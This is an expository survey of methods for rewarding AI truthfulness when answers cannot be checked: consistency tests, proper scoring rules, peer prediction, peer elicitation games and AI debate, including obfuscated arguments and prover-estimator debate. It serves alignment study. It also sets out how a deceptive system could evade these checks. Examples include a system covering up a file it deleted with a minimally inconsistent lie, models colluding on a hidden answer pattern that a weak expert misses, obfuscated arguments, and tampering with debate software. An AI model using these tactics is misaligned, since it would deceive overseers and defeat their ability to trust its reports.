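Many false accounts of events contain no inconsistency, unlike a false claim about a map, which must have a fault somewhere. If the reward depends only on consistency, a system gets the same reward for a coherent lie as for the truth, so the margin for honesty is zero. More capable systems can also stay coherent more easily. GPT-4 seriously violated the negation rule about a fifth as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did, and a system that avoids contradictions without trying to can presumably also do so deliberately.

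The counterargument is that the truth already agrees with every fact, while a liar has to make a false story fit each fact that a judge might check. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could expose lies if truthful answers are easier to keep consistent than false ones. How quickly lying gets harder as the number of facts grows depends on how the liar finds its story.

Suppose a system has to search through possible stories for one that fits the facts, and each new fact rules out half of the remaining stories. One story in 1,024 fits ten facts, and about one in a million fits 20. Each fact doubles the amount of searching, so a system that searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts. A judge who keeps adding facts stays ahead unless the system's speed doubles with each one.

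A liar that knows the truth doesn't have to search like this, because it can alter as few facts as possible. Suppose a system deletes an important file and tries to hide what it did. Blaming a power cut would conflict with the electricity company's records, the server's clock and the state of the other files, but blaming an unrecorded mistake by an employee might conflict with nothing. A hundred more questions about the server would barely make this second lie harder to maintain, because the system could answer all of them truthfully.

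Checking more facts helps only if the true and false accounts disagree about them. Let $S$ be the set of accounts that agree with every fact the judge can check. Requiring consistency with those facts makes the true answer necessary only if every account in $S$ gives that answer to the judge's question. Otherwise, the true answer is necessary only until the system finds an account in $S$ that gives a different one. A more capable system can find more of the accounts in $S$, but it can't add any unless it can tamper with the records.

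Judges can rarely check every fact. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks can establish an argument only if the argument is small or it would take many errors to make it wrong. Suppose an account makes 1,000 checkable claims and the judge checks 50 at random. If a clumsy lie makes 60 of them false, the judge has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If a better liar needs only one false claim, the chance falls to 5%, and the judge would have to check 960 claims to reach 96%.

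In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded based on its own evaluation of its answers, and its accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to just 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. The result doesn't cover a model that can recognise which questions have known answers, which could answer those correctly and still exploit the evaluator on the rest.

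## Can models be rewarded for truth when nobody can check the answer?

Consistency checks compare a system's answers with one another. A designer can also compare the answers of different systems. Economists worked out how to pay people based on comparisons between their answers long before anyone tried this on AI. Their method builds on an older way of paying forecasters whose predictions can eventually be checked.

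### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. We could pay her according to the probability she gave to whatever happens, or according to the logarithm of that probability, which is zero if she was certain and correct and negative otherwise. The table shows her expected earnings under each rule.

| Reported chance of rain | Average pay by probability | Average pay by logarithm |
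|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −∞ |

The first rule rewards exaggeration. Under the second, she does best by reporting the 70% she believes. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the honest report always has a higher expected score than any other report. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score used earlier to measure forecasting error, once its sign is reversed so that higher is better.

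Both rules compare the forecast with an outcome, so the designer needs another method if nobody will ever learn the right answer.

### Predicting another person's report

*Peer prediction* uses another participant's report as the outcome. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it for things like product reviews in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004 manuscript, published in 2005). In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer can work out that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the website paid her for agreeing with the next review, she could expect to earn more by claiming she was satisfied.

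The website instead turns her review into a forecast of the next review and scores that forecast by the logarithmic rule. If she says she was dissatisfied, the website forecasts a 54% chance that the next reviewer will say they were satisfied. If she says she was satisfied, it forecasts 71%. She was in fact dissatisfied and believes the chance is 54%, so she expects an honest review to score −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. She doesn't have to calculate anything if she trusts the website to do it correctly. Miller and colleagues also show that multiplying all the scores by a large enough number can make it worthwhile for her to test the product carefully.

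Honesty is not the only equilibrium under these rules. If every buyer claims to be satisfied, whatever happened, each earns the logarithm of 0.71, about −0.34, and a buyer who alone reports dissatisfaction earns about −0.62. Honest buyers earn −0.63 on average. Buyers therefore earn more in the uninformative equilibrium than in the honest one, and they don't have to test the product.

Miller and colleagues suggest taking each buyer's payment out of another buyer's score. This fixes the total, so the buyers can't all gain by colluding, but colluding can still save them the effort of testing. They also suggest choosing the second review at random after all the reviews are in, and calling in an outside expert when the reports look suspicious. The expert helps only if somebody can judge the product.

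Their method also requires the designer to know the underlying probabilities. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removed this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric one, and people earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

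In an invented example, 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the average prediction is that 75% will say so. "Yes" scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and "no" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The capital is Harrisburg, so the higher score goes to the correct minority. This happens because people who know the capital is not Philadelphia tend to know that many others get it wrong, while people who believe it is Philadelphia rarely expect disagreement.

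The method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so they expect their answer to be more common than others predict. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the answer is no more common than predicted and scores zero. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, projects have applied the method to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. Researchers have since proposed many similar mechanisms, and Lehmann (2024) suggests in a review that simple ones may be easier to test and apply.

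### A weak model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, may be much weaker and only has to predict what the participants say. Each participant takes turns as the *source*, whose answer the expert reads, and the *target*, whose answer the expert predicts. The source's score is

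$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

where $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ is the target's, and the probabilities are the expert's. If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's from 20% to 60%, the source earns 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The score is summed over all targets and experts.

The second term removes the reward for saying the same thing every time. If all participants always answer "yes", the expert can predict this without reading anything, so every source earns zero. Always answering "yes" is still an equilibrium, but it earns a lower reward than honest and informative answers.

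Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. The average score equals the *mutual information* between two participants' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Altering an answer can't make it more informative about what the others believe.

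But altering an answer doesn't always make it less informative. If every participant swapped "true" and "false", and the expert knew this, the answers would carry just as much information and earn the same scores. So the theorem shows that honesty is one of the best equilibria, but doesn't rule out others that are equally good.

Theorem 2 replaces the shared prior with a large and diverse group. If the priors of $n$ participants and $m$ experts are independent draws from the same population, honesty is an approximate equilibrium when both groups have at least this many members:

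$$\frac{16B}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta} + \frac{B}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that anyone can gain by deviating, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. $B$ is the sum of a bound on how strongly one answer can bear on another and a bound on how far two priors can disagree. In a large group, a lie designed to suit one listener no longer benefits the liar.

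For a question with four options, with $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its results have to be judged without support from the formula.

### When participants outgrow the expert

In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy using questions from a set of about 37,000, without the right answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered the questions, and a model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on an ordinary model judge's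 verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

This training used DPO on fixed pairs of answers, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a model could learn to exploit the score. Cundy and Gleave found that models trained with DPO rarely learn which lies escape a detector, while models trained with a method that explores more do learn this.

The researchers also tested how well the scores distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. An ordinary judge, which reads an answer and rates it from 1 to 10, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

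A similar pattern appeared when they measured how the scores correlated with correctness, using participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

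All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Still, the correlations for the two methods move in opposite directions. With the largest expert, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers.

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of harm, while a capable juror can work out most of the case alone. Before each prediction, the expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers. A capable expert might learn from these that a source always lies and then use its lies as evidence, which may be another reason false testimony does it less harm.

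The trend is uneven, however. In one test with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one honest and one deceptive, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion one and 74% with a 7-billion one. A developer therefore can't predict from the size gap alone which expert will work. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some questions that somebody can check.

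It also works best in subjects where answers are already easiest to check. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects.

### Judges who score one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer scoring to the judges instead. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn rewards based on how their labels compare with one another's, and the generator earns a reward for matching the majority's label.

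Suppose two discriminators judge eight answers in two batches of four. For each batch, the designer counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs. If both discriminators call the same two answers correct and the other two incorrect, the counts form the left matrix. If both call all four answers correct, the counts form the right matrix.

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=4, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=0$$

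The reward is the product of the two batches' determinants, which is 16 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Rewarding agreement alone would have given both pairs the same reward.

Chen and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each discriminator. But if one of the two discriminators reversed all its verdicts, each determinant would be −4 and their product would still be 16, so a discriminator that is always wrong gets the same reward as one that is always right. They deal with this by starting from truthful models and limiting how far training can change them.

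They tested the method with three discriminators of about 7 billion parameters each. Ten rounds of the game changed the discriminators' probabilities but not their parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the majority was right on 87.0% of questions, versus 78.0% for the best alternative method. Part of this gain came from weaker models catching up with the strongest, which had scored 82.9% alone before the game. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If most discriminators are wrong about a question, the majority gives the generator the wrong target.

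### Informative agreement and truth

These scores require *informative agreement*, which means a participant's reports must help predict other reports beyond what was already predictable. Truthful reports usually do this, because participants who look into the same question tend to find the same facts. But participants can also agree for other reasons.

Models can agree on a wrong answer because they make the same mistakes. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, which they justify by running the models separately. This stops the models from copying one another, but if they have learned the same falsehood from similar training data, they will still repeat it.

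In an invented example, a batch contains 100 answers, half of them correct. All the other discriminators judge by a textbook that is wrong about 10 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones. A more capable discriminator knows both the truth and the textbook's answers. If it reports the truth, its determinant with each of the others is 40 × 40 − 10 × 10 = 1,500. If it repeats the textbook, the determinant is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Over two such batches, repeating the textbook earns nearly three times as much, so the margin for truth is negative. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes each discriminator has only its own opinion and doesn't separately know what its peers will say.

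Miller and colleagues described a human version of this problem, in which yes-men have their own view and also some idea of the boss's. If both help predict what the boss will say, no scoring rule can extract the employee's own view alone. They recommend asking separately for any knowledge that would help predict the other reports. On a panel of economists and computer scientists, for example, each reviewer could give separate ratings of a proposal from the perspective of each discipline. Prelec's method similarly asks for a prediction as well as an answer. This can help if enough participants know the textbook is wrong, as in the Philadelphia example, but not if they all believe it.

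Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when several participants lie, varying how many of four were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one liar, but the liars scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants did better with one or two liars, and the results were mixed with three. Even then, a participant generally did better by being honest than by lying if the other three's behaviour stayed the same.

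Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method simply rewards whatever resembles the majority. They used models from different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and found a similar advantage for weak experts. They found it again with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback. However, the deceptive models had no shared plan in any of these tests, and the researchers leave guarantees against collusion to later work.

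Participants with a shared plan wouldn't have to consider the question. Suppose they all answer "yes" if the question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise. An expert that detects the pattern can predict every answer in advance, so the participants earn nothing. If the expert doesn't detect it, each source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 50% to 100% and earns 0.69. Honest participants who agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions would earn only 0.19 on average.

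Theorem 1 rules out this plan by assuming that participants' reports depend only on their honest answers. A group more capable than the expert could choose a pattern too complicated for the expert to detect. A wide capability gap could therefore help a group of liars avoid detection, even though it helps a weak expert expose a lone liar.

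## Why should honesty win a debate before a weaker judge?

A group of models can profit from a shared lie only if the lie raises everyone's reward. *Debate* prevents this by making one system's gain the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
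3. The systems take turns making short statements.
4. A judge, who may know far less than either system, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Each system's reward depends only on winning.

Nobody assigns the sides, so both systems are free to give the true answer. They can be copies of one model, which trains by playing against itself. After training, the model can answer questions without debating.

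The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose that, as a result, a true answer always beats a false one. If both systems tell the truth, each wins half the time. One that switches to a lie always loses, so the margin for honesty is 1/2. Two liars would also each win half the time, but either could win every time by switching to the truth. A pair of liars is therefore not an equilibrium, although it can be one when models are rewarded for agreeing.

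### From a broad claim to one fact

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as one example. In a small version, one system (the claimant) says there are seven primes up to 16, and the other (the challenger) disputes it. The correct count is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check the whole range.

1. The claimant has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. It says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so the challenger disputes the second.
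2. The claimant splits the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The challenger disputes the two.
3. The claimant says there is one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. The challenger disputes the last count.
4. The claimant says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. The challenger disputes 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the challenger wins.

The two parts must add up to the disputed count, so if that count is false, at least one part is false. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The earlier method for checking sums also forced a cheater to defend smaller and smaller lies, but it relied on random numbers to catch the cheater. Here an opponent has to catch the cheater, and to do that the opponent needs to know which part is false.

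Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In another example from Irving and colleagues, two systems debate where a user should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A judge might choose Bali after two statements and Alaska after three, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

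The two systems leave out most of what they know about Alaska and Bali and follow a single line of argument. If a system switches its answer to Hawaii during the debate, it should lose, because it has conceded that its first answer wasn't the best.

### Why alternating moves reach PSPACE

To work out which questions a debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. Alone, $H$ can answer a question $q$ only if it is of a kind solvable in polynomial time. If one system may first give $H$ a statement $x$, the answer is "yes" when some $x$ makes $H$ accept. This is the definition of NP, with $x$ as the certificate.

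A second move lets an opponent reply with a statement $y$. The first system now wins only if it can find an $x$ that $H$ accepts no matter which $y$ the opponent chooses. An optimal opponent will find a damaging reply if there is one, so if its reply fails, the judge can infer from reading that one reply that every other would fail too.

With two moves, a system can therefore defend the claim that no better answer exists, which is often hard to certify. It proposes the best answer it knows, the opponent looks for a better one, and the judge compares the two. Each further move adds another "for some" ($\exists$) or "for all" ($\forall$) to the claim.

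| Moves | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ accepts | P |
| 1 | $\exists x:\ H(q,x)$ accepts | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)$ accepts | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \dots:\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ accepts | PSPACE |

The last row is the main theorem, that for every question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer. A calculation with limited memory can still run for $2^{100}$ steps, but each round of debate halves the part in dispute. The claimant states the contents of the memory at the end and halfway through, and the challenger picks the half that contains an error. After 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The memory has to be limited because the claimant writes out all of it each round.

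The underlying mathematics is much older than the proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1981 work on "alternating Turing machines".

### The premises

The theorem assumes optimal debaters. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, but the debaters must be equally able, because a liar wins if its opponent can't find the false half. Training one model against itself keeps the two sides equal, but both can still be poor at refuting lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both sides become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a side that starts lying again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether it is realistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful.

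The judge also has to be right about the last step. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the claimant says 26, counting 91 as a prime. The challenger can only narrow the dispute to 91, and a judge who believes 91 is prime will then declare the claimant the winner. With one more move, the challenger could fix this by pointing out that 91 is 7 × 13. More moves help only if they lead to a fact the judge gets right. As with any other verifier, the judge's worst errors matter more than average accuracy, because a liar can choose where to put the false claim.

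With human judges, the last step may be a matter of opinion. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe. In theory, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit the result, but experiments are needed to find out whether people reach that level.

The third premise is that one side's gain is the other's loss. Rewarding both systems whenever both seem honest would mean they could earn more by telling matching lies. The premise also fails if a system can tamper with the software that runs the debate, since it could then arrange for both sides to win.

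None of these premises proves that lies are harder to defend than to refute when the judge is a person. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, shows why this matters in a small model with two possible answers. Each piece of evidence moves the judge by a fixed amount, which differs slightly between the true answer and the false one. Both debaters give whichever answer is easier to support, true or false, even if they slightly prefer the judge to reach the other one.

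### How little the judge has to read

A debate about a long calculation could produce a transcript that no person has time to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, how much of it the judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question, $DQC(f)$, as the fewest bits a judge can read, from the question and the transcript together, and still be sure of the right verdict.

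Any computer calculation breaks down into small operations called gates, most of which combine two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names one gate that is wrong. The judge reads the name, that gate's two inputs and its output. If the gate should give 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the claimant wrote 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, the judge can see the error without reading anything else. Naming one of $s$ gates takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so

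$$DQC(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

For a calculation with about a million gates, this is 23 bits.

Their main theorem extends the result to everything that debate can efficiently decide:

$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on this length. To prove one direction, they start from an ordinary debate before a polynomial-time judge. The judge's own reasoning is a calculation with polynomially many gates, so the claimant can write that out as well, and the challenger can point to an error in it. For the other direction, a judge who reads $k$ bits has fewer than $2^k$ places where it could ever look. When $k$ is proportional to $\log n$, this number is polynomial, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript.

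By the same count, if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ of them. Choosing which bits to read at random lowers this minimum by at most about three.

The paper puts the number of queries at around 20 for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is roughly the minimum, since the theorem allows any fixed multiple of $\log n$. If the judge's reasoning took a trillion gates, the method above would need 43 bits, which is still very little to read. The challenger's work is more demanding, because the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong gate.

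### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can go wrong because real debaters have limits. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that in their debates between people about physics, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has managed to factor it. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

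- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
- It has no prime factor above $X$.

At least one of these claims is false, but being able to tell reliably which one would let an opponent factor the number. The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way. After 20 rounds of splitting there are about a million claims, of which at most two are false. The challenger can only guess which half to dispute, whereas in the debate about primes up to 16 it always knew because it could count the primes for itself.

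Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring is known to be hard. But they also give a general recipe for defending a false statement $F$. The debater picks a related statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is false, only the first claim is wrong. If $A$ is true, only the second is wrong, because $F$ is false. A debater who doesn't know whether $A$ is true can't tell which claim is wrong. Repeating this ten times gives 1,024 claims with one error among them.

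Suppose the judge sides with the claimant unless the challenger finds a false claim. A challenger who has to guess finds the error once in 1,024 attempts, so a lying claimant wins 99.9% of the time. An honest claimant with a flawless argument always wins, an advantage of about 0.1 percentage points. But if honest claimants lose 1% of the time through innocent mistakes, they win about 0.9 percentage points less often than liars, and lying is the better strategy. A larger penalty for proven errors would also punish innocent mistakes.

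The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest ones can also be long. An honest challenger to an obfuscated argument says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where, and a dishonest challenger can say the same of a correct argument. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out two honest arguments about physics, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. On the bottom-level claims, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 96% against nearly 100%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

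An expert may still sense that an argument is suspicious, so one commenter suggested debating whether it is suspicious instead. The reply was that this sense often comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to break into steps a layperson can check. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often a determined expert would fail to find them.

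The central claim that honesty wins fails for obfuscated arguments, even when the liar is no more able or knowledgeable than its opponent. Such an argument is easy to build, but finding its flaw may be as hard as factoring a large number. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power.

### Debate that an honest system can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which the honest side can win with little more computing power than the task itself requires, even if the dishonest side has unlimited power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts quickly.

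They treat a task as a list of $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves students' learning. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a flaw is clear is a question for people, but the systems can predict what people would say. The debate then has three stages:

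1. The claimant carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including its predictions of human judgements.
2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking for at most one human judgement.

If there were 200 studies with five questions about each, people checking everything would make 1,000 judgements, but in the debate they make only one. The honest challenger can always find an error by carrying out the same instructions and comparing the results. This takes time proportional to $T \log T$, barely more than doing the task. A liar can't hide a flaw in steps it invented, because the instructions fix the steps and the challenger can do each of them itself.

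The single-prover methods described earlier can't replace debate, because they need an exact specification and human judgement doesn't have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about such proofs fail when a calculation has to consult a source whose inner workings are unknown.

People also disagree, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. The claimant might predict that 75% of people would call a study flawed. The two systems then draw a "yes" or "no" with that probability, using the sum of two random numbers, one from each system, so that neither controls the outcome. If the challenger thinks a prediction is wrong, it stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

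This version works well only if small errors in the predictions can't change the result much. An average over many people's answers meets this condition, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd doesn't, because one mistake reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number $K$. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task, though it can still be impractically large. With $K = 1$, the figures in their written protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, although their computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

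These guarantees hold for a narrower class of problems than the original theorem, which covers calculations with exponentially many steps. The claimant has to write out the whole argument, and a person must be able to judge each step. The new theorem covers only calculations that people could have checked by reading a transcript of manageable length. Debate saves them most of that reading, but it doesn't extend what they could verify with enough time.

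Capable models may often solve problems in ways that don't fit this limit. A companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers a system that has learned shortcuts no person can judge directly. Suppose it solves a problem using 10,000 of these shortcuts, and each takes 10,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has 100 million steps, which may be far too many to write out.

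If the claimant writes only its own 10,000 steps and the challenger picks one to expand into another 10,000, the debate takes only 20,000 steps, but a dishonest claimant can hide an error. It can fill its argument with questions that neither system can answer and give a false answer to just one of them. The challenger knows that something is wrong but not which step to pick, and would have to expand all 10,000 to be sure of finding the error.

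## Can debate rules stop a liar from hiding a flaw in a very long argument?

Under the original debate rules, an obfuscated argument wins because the challenger has to say where the flaw is and can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the challenger only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

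### Betting against the estimates

In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice (the prover) defends an answer, and Bob (the estimator) says how likely it is to be right. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
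4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

At the end, the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

When Alice calls a probability too high or too low, she is in effect betting at Bob's odds. If she calls his 90% too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Bob gains whatever she loses. The judge settles only the last bet. Each earlier bet is settled by Bob's own figures, because his probabilities for the sub-claims imply a probability for the claim she split. If she called his earlier figure too low and the implied one is higher, she gains.

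Suppose Alice's argument needs ten sub-claims to be true, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can now give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true instead of guessing which one is false. If Alice bets that this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

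*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, compares this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but perhaps neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. A reviewer in Bob's role can give the code a low chance of working without naming a bug. A programmer with good code can respond with tests.

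### Stable arguments

Bob can use the same doubts against a correct argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob again gives each a 90% chance and says that exactly one is false. His figures are consistent and give the conclusion no chance of being true, although he is off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim. In an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, he would need to be off by only 0.001 on each, and Alice would gain almost nothing by betting against him.

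Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. A split into sub-claims is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in each sub-claim's probability cause an error of at most $\rho\epsilon$ in the conclusion's probability. An argument with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$, and one with 1,000 has $\rho = 1{,}000$. In an example from the paper, a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Here $\rho = 4$, so to give the conclusion a 0% chance, Bob must be off by at least 0.25 on some study.

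The stakes also rise by a factor of $\rho$ from one bet to the next, so that Bob loses more later if he lies early in the debate. Suppose the drug works, $\rho = 4$ and there is only one split. Alice starts with a payment of 1/16 times the probability that Bob gives her answer. The stake is 1/4 for the bet on her answer and 1 for the final bet, which is on one study.

If Bob falsely says that the drug has no chance of working, he avoids losing the 1/16. But if he then gives accurate probabilities for the studies, they contradict his first figure and he loses 1/4. If he instead keeps his story consistent, he has to be off by at least 0.25 on some study. Alice then picks that study, the judge rules on it, and Bob loses at least 1/4. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help him, so he does better by telling the truth from the start.

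With $d$ rounds of splitting, an honest Alice with a stable argument can get an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If she sometimes lies, Bob can limit her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly.

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that stability is required "for usefulness, but not for safety". Safety here means that Alice can't profit from lying, which Bob can ensure even if her argument is unstable. Usefulness means that she can earn a reward by telling the truth. If her only argument for a true answer is unstable, Bob may be able to defeat it. The rules therefore fail to reward some true answers, but they still don't reward false ones. Developers can detect this problem from Alice's average reward, which stays below a known level unless her answers are mostly right.

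This separation fails in one case. Alice can make an unstable argument stable by offering many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the rules don't check. If 20 studies use the same faulty data, the error affects all of them.

### What Bob needs to know

The safety result depends on Bob finding probabilities that Alice can't beat. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with not much more computing power than she has, even if he can't solve the sub-claims. They start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could use some strategy to detect a pattern in his errors, they adjust his estimates to remove it. After a limited number of adjustments, no detectable pattern is left.

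Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good Bob exists, but training has to find him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under such rules in *When Debate Fails*, but the models settled into degenerate strategies. The bound on Bob's effort also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

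A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the set-up assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were a stronger model, he expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Prover-estimator debate therefore requires Bob to be about as capable as Alice, even though it allows for a weak judge.

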